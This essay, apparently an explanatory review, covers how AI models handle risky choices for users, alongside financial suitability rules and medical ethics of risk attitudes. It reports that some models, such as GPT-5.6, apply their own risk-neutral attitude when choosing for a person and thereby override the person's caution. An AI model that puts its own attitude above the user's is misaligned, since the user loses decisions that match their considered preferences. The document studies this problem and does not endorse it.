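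Safety training might account for some of the caution. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. But this doesn't explain why so many newer models have moved towards risk neutrality, and Mikaelson and colleagues don't know which training methods are responsible.

### Choosing for a person

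Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that the tokens would go to a human user or to another AI system, and asked them to estimate what that recipient would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents for six of the nine models. For the other three, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, the certainty equivalents stayed close to 9.5 whoever received the tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
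|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five models were more cautious for a human than for themselves. Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came fairly close to the 8.4 tokens of a typical student. When told that each token would pay the person $10, Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious by another 0.67 tokens, while GPT-5.6 still didn't change.

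These results suggest that a risk-neutral default can correct users even if nobody has decided that they need correcting. A person who values the gamble at 8.4 tokens would rather have 9 for certain, but GPT-5.6 would gamble on their behalf. An assistant that used the prospect-theory correction would do the same, but its designers would at least have had to argue that the person's caution was a mistake. This is an inference from a game in which the models knew nothing about the person they were choosing for. None of the money gambles involved a loss, so they don't show directly what these models would do with the £150 toss.

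A risk-neutral default can also override caution that hardly anyone considers a mistake. Mikaelson and colleagues found that several models treat an amount of money as equal to its value to the person. A user with £20,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would value an even chance of winning £20,000 or nothing at about £8,284, so they would prefer a sure £9,000. An assistant that ranked options by their average in pounds would choose the gamble, because its average is £10,000. The prospect-theory correction would avoid this error if it measured the user's utilities accurately.

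### Telling a model how cautious to be

The obvious way to fit a model to a user is to tell it the user's attitude to risk. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, tested this on ten models using Holt and Laury's list of ten choices. They told each model to act as a very cautious person or as someone who loves taking risks, and ran each version 35 times. Most models changed their choices a great deal, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded, and DeepSeek-chat took more risks when told to be cautious. Developers therefore have to check the direction of the change as well as its size.

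A large shift in a model's risk-taking doesn't show that it can match a particular person. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of a game about racing to develop AI, models chose the unsafe option 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points more often when the instructions described the boldest of six characters instead of the most cautious. Tak and colleagues found that a prompt describing mild fear stopped their model from gambling, however good the odds. A cautious person might want a £200 prize before risking £100, but they wouldn't want their assistant to refuse the same bet for £1,000. Altering the model's internal activations produced more gradual changes, but less reliable ones.

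When told to be risk-averse, models can also adopt behaviour that people associate with caution but that does the user no good. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, however cautious you are. A lower bid can't reduce the price you pay if you win, and it may lose you an item you would have been glad to buy. But models told to be risk-averse bid an average of 4.71 below the item's value, compared with 2.67 without the instruction.

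A specific rule might work better than a description of a character. The user could approve an instruction such as "take an even-odds bet only if the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss". Mikaelson and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. When a scenario included a definite threshold, such as a level at which a bank would be seized, changes of wording moved cautious answers by only 1–6% of the range between the lowest and highest payoffs, compared with 15–24% in three scenarios without a threshold. But the researchers didn't test rules supplied by users, and a rule about even-odds bets doesn't cover decisions about insurance.

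Developers can also train an attitude to risk into a model. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training on a written description of a cautious character raised one model's score on questions about risk aversion from 0.529 to 0.951. Its score on questions about short-sightedness also rose, from 0.329 to 0.703, so developers who change a model's attitude to risk should check what else has changed. This kind of training could make an assistant generally cautious, but it doesn't fit the assistant to an individual.

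### Training a model to match individuals

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had one AI model write descriptions of 400 imaginary people, then asked two small models, Llama3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, to judge each person's attitude to risk. Both usually described women and older people as more cautious. They also gave lower figures for these groups when asked how much of $10 each person would put into shares. But the differences almost disappeared when the models chose between gambles and sure amounts on each person's behalf, so a model that describes someone as cautious may not choose cautiously for them.

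Liu and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of statements for each imaginary person, one that matched the attitude the model had assigned and one that didn't. For someone labelled risk-seeking, the matching statement might describe the thrill of a risky bet. The training made the models more likely to produce the matching statements and less likely to produce the others. To test the result, they wrote new descriptions of people who were bold or cautious about gains and losses, had the models choose on these people's behalf, and estimated λ and the curvature of the value function from the choices.

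Most of the estimates moved in the intended direction, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But the models remained far from representing a cautious person. For people described as cautious about both gains and losses, Llama's average λ rose from 0.32 to 0.55, so losses still counted for less than gains. OLMo's rose from 1.03 to 1.09. The average for real people is about 2.

We can see what this means by putting the average estimates, including curvature, into the formula for an even-odds bet that could lose $100.

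| Choosing for a cautious person | Smallest acceptable prize before training | Smallest acceptable prize after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | $36 | $44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | $99 | $99 |

A person with λ = 2 who valued each dollar equally would want at least $200. Larger models might do better, but the labels are also a problem because they came from a model's guesses about imaginary people. Llama labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse, and 24.5% of the men. Training on such labels could teach an assistant to turn down good bets for a user because she is a woman.

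Models that assess investors have similar problems. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), three models gave higher risk scores to younger, wealthier and more experienced investors, which can be a reasonable first guess. But Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, found that models' assessments of users' appetite for risk also varied with details that shouldn't affect them, such as country or gender. A user's own statements and decisions are better evidence of their attitude to risk than the habits of similar people.

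### Measuring a user's attitude

An assistant that can follow a precise attitude to risk still needs to find out its user's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three ways of fitting an assistant to a user: imitating what the user does, following what the user says, and building a model of the user's preferences from their choices. Each needs different data, and some kinds are much better than others.

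An assistant could easily offer its user the kinds of choices that economists use in experiments, such as a list like Holt and Laury's, random pairs of lotteries, or a set of lotteries arranged from safest to riskiest. But Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones well, and that different methods can give different results for the same person. They consider people's actual behaviour and general descriptions of their attitude to risk more reliable than hypothetical or lottery choices.

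A vague question such as "How willing are you to take risks?" could work better than a precise choice between gambles, perhaps because people can draw on years of decisions when they answer it. A choice between unfamiliar lotteries may depend on a passing mood or a slip in arithmetic. But the assistant can't tell from a general answer exactly which risks a user would accept. Two users might both call themselves "fairly cautious", even though one would risk £100 for an even chance of £160 and the other would want £300.

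A person's real decisions can be used to measure their attitude to risk, but only for the kind of decision they were making. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, 341 people took a test of their attitude to risk, with real rewards, before the AI race. Their scores had almost no correlation (−0.015) with how often they later chose the unsafe option. Mikaelson and colleagues also point out that people can be bold with money and careful with their health. An assistant that manages savings should therefore give most weight to what its user has done with savings. But past behaviour can include mistakes, and it can't by itself show which choices the user would stand by.

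The same difficulty arises when researchers measure AI systems. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o was risk-neutral, but GPT-4o was the most cautious of the older models on Mikaelson and colleagues' wider set of tests. A developer who wants to match a model to a user should test both the model and the user on decisions like those the assistant will make.

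### Sorting users into a few classes

Because good data are scarce, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting by sorting users into broad classes by their attitude to risk, instead of learning a detailed model of each person. The assistant would then use an attitude suited to the user's class. This requires little information about each user, and developers can test a few settings far more thoroughly than a separate one for each user.

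The harm from a poor fit depends on how unusual the user is. Suppose a developer offers three classes of assistant, which will risk £100 on a fair coin toss only for a prize of at least £110, £160 or £220. A user with λ = 2 needs more than £200, so the most cautious class suits them well. They miss out only on tosses with prizes between £200 and £220, each worth less than £10 to them. A user with λ = 5 needs more than £500 but gets the same class. The assistant will accept a toss for £250 on their behalf, which this user considers as bad as losing £25 for certain.

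## What must a financial adviser do when a client fears losses or sells in a panic?

Regulators have had to work out in detail what an adviser owes a client who seems too frightened of losses, so their rules are a useful comparison for an AI assistant that manages someone's savings. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, requires financial firms to check that each investment suits the particular client. Under the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), tools that classify clients broadly are not fit for this purpose. A firm could therefore get into trouble for using an assistant that sorted its users into three classes of caution.

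The United Kingdom kept the EU's test after Brexit in a nearly identical text, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Regulation Best Interest* requires brokers who advise households to act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, given an investment profile that includes the customer's time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. An older rule, *2111. Suitability*, comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers. It doesn't apply where Regulation Best Interest does, so it now matters mainly for customers such as companies, but FINRA's guidance on it explains terms that both rules use.

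Advisers in the EU must still assess a client's knowledge and experience, even when they recommend simple, cheap and diversified products. Negotiators had agreed to drop the requirement for such products, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*, but the European Parliament unexpectedly voted against the new rules in November this year. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reports that members thought the rules involved too much bureaucracy and offered too little protection.

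### Willingness and capacity

Some people could easily afford a loss but hate the idea of one, and others are eager to risk money they need for rent. British and EU rules deal with this by testing willingness and capacity separately. An investment must fit the client's objectives, including their risk tolerance, and the client must understand the risks and be able to bear them financially. Because an investment has to pass every test, the lower of willingness and capacity sets the limit. Suppose one client could lose £50,000 without changing any plans but is willing to lose only £10,000, while another is willing to lose £50,000 but can afford to lose only £10,000. An adviser should treat £10,000 as the limit for both.

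FINRA combines the two, defining risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness to lose some or all of [the] original investment" for the chance of a higher return. The result is much the same, since the customer needs both. FINRA also notes that people with long time horizons can usually wait for markets to recover but may still not want the risk.

A client's willingness to take risk can also conflict with their goals. Someone who refuses to accept any loss but wants to double their savings in ten years needs a return of about 7.2% a year, which no safe investment is likely to pay. ESMA cites a cautious profile combined with ambitious objectives as an example of a contradiction that the firm should resolve with the client. FINRA similarly tells firms to clarify what the customer intends. The adviser can explain that the client has to give something up, but neither regulator says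 what that should be.

ESMA is more definite about couples and other groups who invest together. If they can't agree on whose objectives or finances to use, the firm should go by the most conservative objectives and the weakest finances, or decline to advise them. ESMA thinks that using an average of their profiles would probably not be in their best interests. Suppose one partner would risk £100 on a coin toss for any prize above £100 (λ = 1) and the other would want more than £300 (λ = 3). An assistant following this approach would use the £300 threshold or decline to advise, rather than use the average of £200.

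To measure a client's willingness to take risk, ESMA wants firms to ask how large a loss the client would accept over a given period, rather than whether they feel comfortable with risk. This advice is in tension with Clatterbuck and colleagues' conclusion that general descriptions are more reliable than hypothetical choices.

### A client who wants to sell everything

Suppose a client's £100,000 investment in a share fund has fallen by 30% to £70,000. They won't need the money for 25 years, and they have a secure job and £60,000 in a savings account. A year ago they told their adviser they could accept a fall of this size, but now they want to sell everything.

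An adviser may advise a client not to sell in a panic, but that advice is a recommendation, subject to the same rules as any other. ESMA's guidelines apply to advice to buy, hold or sell, or not to. FINRA's rule also covers explicit advice to hold, though not silence. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019, it treated silence as advice to hold if the broker has agreed to monitor the account.

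An adviser who says "don't sell" therefore needs good reason to think that the fund still suits this client. The client has ample capacity for loss but may no longer be willing to bear it. They may have misjudged last year how a fall would feel, or they may be in a mood that will pass. The rules require the firm to keep its information up to date and to work with the client to resolve any contradictions in it, but they don't specify which answer reveals the client's real attitude. If the client has calmed down, understands the figures and still can't accept another 30% fall, the fund no longer suits them, however long they could wait for it to recover.

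The client could also sell only some of their investments. The SEC's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations* explains that SEC staff expect brokers and advisers to consider the reasonably available options. If the client sold half, another 30% fall would cost them £10,500 instead of £21,000. An adviser might reasonably recommend this to someone who can bear some of that £21,000 loss but not all of it.

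The adviser should also avoid arguing that the client only loses money by selling. The client has £70,000 either way, and the argument encourages them to keep comparing it with £100,000. It would be more useful to compare what the £70,000 might do from now on in the fund and in cash. Suppose the fund's compound growth rate averages 7% a year with a standard deviation of 16%, years are independent, and cash compounds at 3%. The fund then has about a 40% chance of doing worse than cash over one year, but only about an 11% chance over 25 years. These figures could change the client's mind without anyone overruling their attitude to risk. The adviser should add that the next 25 years may not follow the model.

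American brokers must disclose their fees and conflicts of interest in writing, before or when they make a recommendation. This matters when a client wants to sell, because an adviser who charges 1% a year on the client's £70,000 would lose £700 a year if the client left, while one paid by commission would profit from the sale. In Britain and the EU, the adviser must give the client a report that explains how the advice fits their objectives, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. If the advice is to switch into another fund, the firm must also be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

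The report is a record of the advice, but a careful adviser would also note what the client said last year, what they say now and which figures they saw. Under FINRA's more flexible rule, advice to hold a blue-chip share usually needs little documentation, but advice to hold a large position in a single risky share usually needs more. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has separate guidance on "insistent clients", who want to act against their adviser's recommendation. It suggests that the firm explain why it disagrees and what the risks are, and get the client to acknowledge that they are going against its advice.

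If the client still wants to sell, the suitability rules don't let the adviser veto the sale, because they govern what the adviser recommends. Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, doesn't provide a veto either. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, but it also forbids unreasonable barriers to leaving a product, and the FCA accepts that customers are responsible for their own decisions. It seems acceptable for the adviser to give a clear warning and a chance to reconsider, but not to ignore the client's calls for a week in the hope that prices recover.

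### Adviser, manager or broker

The rules an assistant must follow depend on its role for the client. The table describes the main roles under British and EU rules.

| | Advised account | Discretionary management | Execution-only service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on each trade | The client, after a recommendation | The manager, within an agreed strategy | The client |
| What the firm checks | Risk tolerance, capacity for loss and understanding | The same, but risk and capacity can be judged for the whole portfolio | Nothing about risk tolerance or capacity |
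| What happens if the client wants to sell everything | The adviser can object, but the client decides | The client changes or ends the agreement | The broker sells |

In an intermediate kind of service, the firm gives no advice but checks whether the client has enough knowledge and experience to understand the product. If not, the firm warns the client, who can ask to go ahead anyway. The firm has to record the warning, the client's request and whether the firm agreed to it.

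An assistant with authority over a user's savings is most like a discretionary manager. Such a manager can hold the fund through a 30% fall without asking the client, who agreed to the strategy beforehand, presumably when calmer. This gives the client some protection against panic, but the manager can't treat the original agreement as permanent. Firms that assess suitability periodically must do so at least once a year, and more often for riskier clients and products.

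An assistant can't avoid these duties by trading without telling the user. FINRA explains that a broker who does this has implicitly recommended the trade. An execution-only assistant could also become an adviser in the middle of a conversation. It gives no advice when it simply carries out a user's order to sell, but if it replies that someone with 25 years to wait should keep the fund, it makes the kind of statement that the suitability rules cover when it comes from a regulated firm.

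FINRA also gives customers some control over narrow bracketing. A broker may judge a recommendation by its effect on the customer's whole portfolio only if the customer agrees. The customer can instead insist that every recommendation match their stated risk tolerance. Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiments suggest that this could lead to worse combinations of investments, so the adviser has good reason to explain the disadvantage, but the customer still decides.

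### Who sells, and does it hurt them?

Panic selling is less common than the advice against it might suggest. *When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2021) examined 653,455 accounts belonging to 298,556 households at a large American broker between 2003 and 2015. It counted a panic sale when a household's holdings of risky assets fell by at least 90% in a month and its net sales were at least half of the original holdings. Over the 13 years, 9.0% of households made a panic sale, and about four in five of those did so only once. About 0.1% of households made one in a typical month, compared with 0.31% in October 2008, the worst month.

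We can't tell from the definition why people sold. The ten months with the highest rates, which Elkind and colleagues call crisis periods, contained 4,455 of the 36,374 sales, or about one in eight. Many of the others may have come from people who were buying a house or moving to another broker. The sample also included only accounts that were still active at the end of 2015, so it probably missed people who sold everything and closed their accounts.

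People who rated their investment experience as excellent were twice as common among crisis sellers as among investors in general, and the figure was similar for those who rated their knowledge as excellent. This supports ESMA's advice that firms shouldn't rely too heavily on clients' self-assessments. Investors over 45, married people and those with dependants were also more likely to sell in a crisis, but some of them may have needed the money sooner than our client does. Elkind and colleagues list men as another high-risk group, but about 95% of the data on gender was missing, and the difference in crisis periods could be due to chance.

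After 30.9% of the panic sales, the household had not returned to risky assets by the end of 2015. This figure overstates how many never return, because people who sold in autumn 2015 had only a few months to return. Of those who did return, 58.5% did so within five months.

Selling sometimes helped. Someone who sold at the start of the financial crisis and stayed out for 15 months avoided a further loss of about 17%, which would be £11,900 on our client's £70,000. But people who stayed out for more than about 34 months missed the recovery, and those who sold after the market's low point in early 2009 generally ended up worse off. An adviser can't tell in the middle of a fall whether selling will help the client. The evidence therefore gives the adviser good reason to ask when the client would buy again, but it doesn't show that every panic sale is a mistake.

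An assistant could try to predict who will panic and make it harder for them to sell. Elkind and colleagues trained a neural network that flagged 69.5% of panic sales a month ahead and cleared 81.5% of the cases without one. But only about 0.13% of the monthly records in their data were followed by a panic sale, so only about one in 200 warnings would be right. Sending a helpful message to everyone flagged would do little harm, but restricting their accounts would inconvenience about 200 people for every panic sale it affected.

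### Do advisers fit the advice to the client?

Advisers have their own attitudes to risk, and these can influence a portfolio more than the client's do. In a 2017 study in Canada, Stephen Foerster, Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found that the identity of a client's adviser explained considerably more of the differences in portfolio risk than a broad set of the client's characteristics, including risk tolerance, age and time horizon. How advisers invested their own money strongly predicted how they invested their clients'. The advised portfolios cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than funds that adjust their risk automatically as the investor ages.

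This suggests that asking about risk tolerance doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the answer. It also suggests testing whether AI assistants give different portfolios to clients with different attitudes. GPT-5.6 might do badly on such a test, because it applied the same attitude whether the tokens were for itself, a person or another AI. A popular model's tastes could affect millions of clients, compared with perhaps a few hundred for a human adviser.

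Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi found in a 2019 study that an automated portfolio tool at an Indian broker reduced, but didn't eliminate, several common errors, including the tendency to sell winning shares while holding on to losing ones. But holding on to losing shares is nearly the opposite of panic selling, so a tool that corrects it might not stop someone from selling everything in a crash. The Canadian study measured how advisers allocate money, so it doesn't show whether they keep frightened clients invested either. An adviser who can keep clients invested might still be keeping some of them in unsuitable funds.

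### When the adviser is an AI

Under the British and EU rules, a firm remains fully responsible for assessing suitability when an automated system gives the advice or makes the trades. ESMA expects firms to tell clients how much humans are involved, to test and monitor their algorithms, and to be ready to suspend advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable. It also suggests that online questionnaires alert clients to answers that seem inconsistent and invite them to reconsider, much as researchers showed people their conflicting choices in the experiments.

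American regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules cover generative AI just as they cover other technology. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology. A broker whose chatbot recommends holding a fund still has to comply with Regulation Best Interest.

The FCA has also chosen to rely on existing rules, such as the Consumer Duty, instead of writing new ones for AI. But in April 2026 Britain introduced a new category called targeted support, which lets authorised firms make suggestions designed for groups of consumers with similar characteristics, without fully assessing each person. This is close to Clatterbuck and colleagues' proposal to sort users into a few classes, though a panicking client who wants to sell everything may need more individual attention.

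The duties above apply to brokers and investment firms, and a company that only offers a general-purpose chatbot may be neither. Whether the chatbot's answers count as regulated advice depends on the country and on how specific and personal they are. In March 2025, ESMA warned consumers about relying on public AI tools for investing. Our client could ask their bank's assistant and a general-purpose chatbot the same question about the £70,000 and get the same answer, even if only the bank had a duty to check whether they could afford another loss.

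### What an adviser may challenge

An adviser can challenge a client's beliefs about the investment, their view of their own expertise and any conflict between their answers. ESMA also expects firms to make sure clients understand how little safe assets usually earn and how the time horizon affects risk. So if our client thinks cash is the safest way to pay for a retirement 25 years away, the adviser should explain how inflation might reduce what the money will buy.

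Once the client understands all this, their unwillingness to take risks limits what the adviser may recommend. The rules don't require the adviser to find out whether that unwillingness comes from loss aversion, pure risk aversion or worry. An adviser who recommended the fund because of the prospect-theory correction would be recommending more risk than the client is willing to take. The correction is therefore hard to reconcile with the suitability rules, at least when the client is still cautious after a proper conversation.

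The rules defer less to clients who want to take risks. An adviser can't recommend risking everything to a client who is willing to lose it but can't afford to, while a client who can afford large losses is free to avoid them. I think this asymmetry is reasonable for advice, because a loss that someone can't afford may leave them without a home or a pension, which no later explanation will repair. But excessive caution has a financial cost too. If our client moves the £70,000 into cash at 3%, it will grow to about £147,000 in 25 years, compared with about £237,000 at a steady 5%. An assistant that always accepted the first request to sell, without showing the user a comparison like this, would be treating a message written in fear as a considered decision.

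## Should doctors follow a patient's attitude to risk?

Cash is safer than shares, so a financial adviser usually knows which option suits a cautious client. But a cautious patient may want more treatment or less, depending on which danger they most want to avoid. *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (Makins, 2023) describes a doctor who can't tell which of two invented diseases a patient has. Examplitis is mostly harmless, but caseopathy is severely disabling. One treatment cures caseopathy but causes unpleasant side effects in everyone who takes it. Giving it guarantees a middling result, while withholding it could lead to the best result or the worst.

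The example has no figures, so suppose the patient rates full health at 100, health with the side effects at 90 and untreated caseopathy at 0. If the chance of caseopathy is 8%, withholding the treatment scores 92 on average and giving it scores 90, so a doctor who went by the average would withhold it. A patient with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² would score withholding at 0.92² × 100 = 84.6, less than the 90 for treatment, and would want the treatment. This patient would want it whenever the chance of caseopathy was above about 5%, while the doctor would give it only above 10%.

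### From values to attitudes to risk

Doctors widely accept that the patient should decide how bad the side effects are. Makins gives two reasons for this and argues that both also apply to risk. Thoma calls the resulting view deferential.

The first reason is autonomy. People have a right to make their own decisions, and a doctor who has to choose for a patient can still respect that right by trying to choose as the patient would. That choice depends partly on the patient's attitude to risk, so a doctor who ignores it will sometimes choose something the patient would not have.

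The second reason to follow a patient's attitude to risk is to benefit the patient. Wellbeing may consist in getting what you prefer, or your preferences may just be good evidence of what will make you better off. Patients have preferences about risks as well as results, and Makins sees no reason to treat the two kinds of preference differently.

The argument from autonomy seems stronger. If Nebel and Buchak are right that neither option is better for a person when reasonable attitudes to risk disagree, a doctor who withholds the treatment at 8% hasn't made a worse choice for the patient, but has still ignored what the patient would have chosen. Makins leaves open whether doctors should defer to irrational attitudes. Patients may make unwise choices for themselves, but that doesn't mean a doctor has to make those choices for them.

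### Attitudes that patients disown

Some people dislike their own attitude to risk. Makins describes one patient who always plays safe but regrets it, because they keep missing out on benefits they want. Another habitually takes risks, including with their health, and thinks this is foolish. A doctor who followed either patient's attitude would choose badly by that patient's own standards. Makins therefore revises the rule so that doctors follow the attitude a patient endorses on reflection.

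This revision also helps answer an objection based on Buchak's theory. If caution is only a way of pursuing one's ends, the objection goes, it may be like a habit of agonising over decisions, and nobody expects a doctor to agonise on behalf of an indecisive patient. Makins answers that people can have desires about their attitudes to risk even if those attitudes aren't themselves desires.

A patient may endorse their own caution and still prefer a bold surgeon, like the nervous investor who hires a bold adviser. In that case, the doctor should follow the patient's instruction to be bold.

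The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies. Debrabander (2023), in *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes*, accepts that patients' views of the results should guide treatment but finds it less obvious that their risk attitudes should. Makins had pointed out that financial planners and others already measure attitudes to risk, but their methods measure how cautious people are, not how cautious they would like to be. The patient who wants treatment at a 5% chance of caseopathy may say, "I worry too much", but that doesn't tell the doctor whether to treat at 8%.

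Other commentators asked where the reflection should stop, since a patient could wish to be bolder but resent that wish as a product of family pressure. They also saw a risk of paternalism, because few people ever think about their attitude to risk, and a doctor who respected only endorsed attitudes could disregard most patients' attitudes. Asking "Do you really want to be this careful?" may also shape a patient's attitude instead of revealing it. Wellesley and Tumilty (2023), in *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk*, add that in mental health care, deferring to risk attitudes could leave doctors less curious about what a patient wants.

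In his response, *Defending deference* (2023), Makins argues that autonomy and the patient's good both support following the attitudes that patients endorse. A weaker rule would avoid some of the objections. Under this rule, the doctor would follow the attitude the patient shows unless the patient has clearly disowned it. The attitudes of people who have never thought about the matter would then still count. Neither rule allows a doctor to override a patient who can still decide, so a patient can refuse an operation even if they have often wished to be braver.

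### What patients want and what doctors bring

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) showed that patients' attitudes to risk can change which treatment is better for them. They interviewed people with operable lung cancer, for whom surgery offered a better chance than radiotherapy of living five years but also a risk of dying from the operation. The patients were strongly averse to risking immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival figures, radiotherapy came out as the better treatment for several of them.

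Patients may choose radiotherapy for reasons other than pure risk aversion. In the figures that McNeil and colleagues used in their 1982 study, patients were more likely to be alive a year after radiotherapy than a year after surgery. A patient who badly wants to see a grandchild born next spring has a good reason to choose radiotherapy, whatever their attitude to risk. Surgery was also more attractive to people in the study who saw life expectancies instead of the chances of surviving to each date. A life expectancy is an average, so it doesn't show the risk of dying early.

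The 1978 interviews may have made patients look too cautious, because they used gambles with a 50% chance of immediate death. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, point out that someone with a moral rule against suicide might refuse such a gamble on principle. They also mention patients who value a quick, dignified death, which is how people often imagine dying in surgery. These patients have no obvious way to express that preference when the questions are only about years of life.

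Treatments change, so a record that a patient "prefers radiotherapy" can go out of date. *Surgery Versus Radiation for Stage 1A NSCLC in Nonagenarians* covers 20 years of early lung cancer in people aged 90 and over. After one year, 86.9% of surgical patients were alive, compared with 82.7% of those who had radiotherapy. After five years, the figures were 38.3% and 23.2%. Doctors may have operated on the healthier patients, so surgery may not explain the whole difference. But a patient who feared an early death might choose differently after seeing figures like these.

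Patients with cancer can also be bold. Warner (2012), in *Gambling on cancer treatments*, reports a study that asked over a hundred patients about choices between safe treatments and hopeful gambles. A clear majority preferred the gambles. In Warner's example, chemotherapy guarantees an extra year or two, while an experimental drug has a 10% chance of working and would then add at least four years. Such a drug would have to add 15 years when it worked to match a sure 1.5 years on average. In *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies*, more than half the patients always chose whichever treatment gave the best chance of being alive in five years. A doctor therefore can't assume that seriously ill people prefer the safer option.

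Makins cites studies from 1985, 1991 and 2000 as evidence that doctors' own attitudes to risk affect their clinical decisions. The 1991 study looked at family doctors' laboratory tests and referrals. If doctors decide whether to order another test based on their own caution, two patients with the same symptoms and wishes can get different care.

Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'*, asked 1,568 French general practitioners to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they were to take risks with their own health and with their patients' health. The average was 5.13 for their own health and 3.31 for their patients'. Fear of lawsuits probably doesn't explain the gap, because lawsuits against GPs are extremely rare in France. The order of the questions didn't affect the answers either.

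The doctors might have been correcting for being bolder about their own health than most people, or they might have been underestimating the risks their patients would accept. We can't tell which from the survey, because it didn't include the patients. Doctors who took more risks with their own health also tended to accept more for their patients, which suggests that any correction was incomplete. But the survey covered only what doctors said about themselves, not what they prescribed.

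Patients' attitudes also seem to influence treatment. *Risk-taking attitudes and their association with process and outcomes of cardiac care* found that heart patients who were more inclined to take risks had bypass surgery more often. Their survival over seven and a half years was no worse.

### Measuring how bad an illness is

A doctor who wants to respect both a patient's values and their caution needs to measure them separately. The standard gamble, a common way to measure the value of a health state, mixes the two. It applies the probability-equivalence method to health. Suppose a patient finds ten years with an illness as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of ten years in full health and a 10% chance of immediate death. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, expected utility theory gives the illness a utility of 0.9.

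Another method, the time trade-off, involves no gamble. Patients state how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with the illness. This patient says 8.1, which gives a score of 0.81 if every year counts equally. According to *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients* (Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues, 1994), the gamble measures strength of preference under risk, while the time trade-off measures it under certainty.

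Two very different patients could give this same pair of answers:

- Ana counts every year equally, rates the illness at 0.81 and has the risk function r(p) = p². A 90% chance of full health gets a weight of 0.9² = 0.81, so it exactly matches the illness.
- Ben maximises expected utility and rates the illness at 0.9, but later years matter less to him. The value he puts on a span of life rises with its square root, and 8.1 healthy years are worth √0.81 = 0.9 of ten.

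The gamble makes Ana's illness look milder than it is, because she is reluctant to risk death. The time trade-off makes Ben's illness look worse than it is, because the years he gives up are the ones he values least. (As Bleichrodt and colleagues argue, loss aversion could also raise the answer to the gamble.)

The difference affects which treatments people can get. Many health services compare treatments by quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by a utility score for the patient's health that year. Curing the illness for ten years gains 1 QALY if the score is 0.9 and 1.9 QALYs if it is 0.81. A service that paid up to £20,000 per QALY would pay up to £20,000 for the cure in the first case and £38,000 in the second. If its patients were like Ana and it used the standard gamble, their caution would nearly halve what it would pay for a risk-free cure.

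Analysts then usually leave caution out of the calculation, because they average QALYs across the possible results. A drug that adds 1.5 healthy years for certain scores the same as one with a 10% chance of adding 15, though many of the cancer patients in Warner's report might prefer the second. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors* describes several proposals for counting such "hope" as part of a drug's value.

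Now suppose Ana can have an operation that will either cure or kill her. The table shows four ways her doctor could decide. The numbers in brackets are the scores for the operation and for living with the illness.

| Method | 85% chance of a cure | 92% chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-gamble score, plain average | Decline (0.85 against 0.90) | Operate (0.92 against 0.90) |
| Time trade-off score, with Ana's caution | Decline (0.72 against 0.81) | Operate (0.85 against 0.81) |
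| Time trade-off score, plain average | Operate (0.85 against 0.81) | Operate (0.92 against 0.81) |
| Standard-gamble score, with Ana's caution | Decline (0.72 against 0.90) | Decline (0.85 against 0.90) |

The first two methods give the choices Ana would make. The third leaves out her caution, and the fourth counts it twice. The first works because the operation has the same form as the gamble in the question, so it might fail for an operation with more than two possible results. Anyone who builds published scores into medical software therefore needs to know which question produced them.

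### What consent law requires

If patients know the risks and can decide for themselves, their doctor doesn't need to factor in their attitude to risk. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of a small, diabetic woman whose baby had a 9–10% risk of getting its shoulders stuck during a natural birth. The risk of permanent injury to the baby was at most 0.1–0.2%. Her obstetrician didn't mention the danger, and the baby was badly injured. There was medical evidence that most women told of the danger would ask for a Caesarean.

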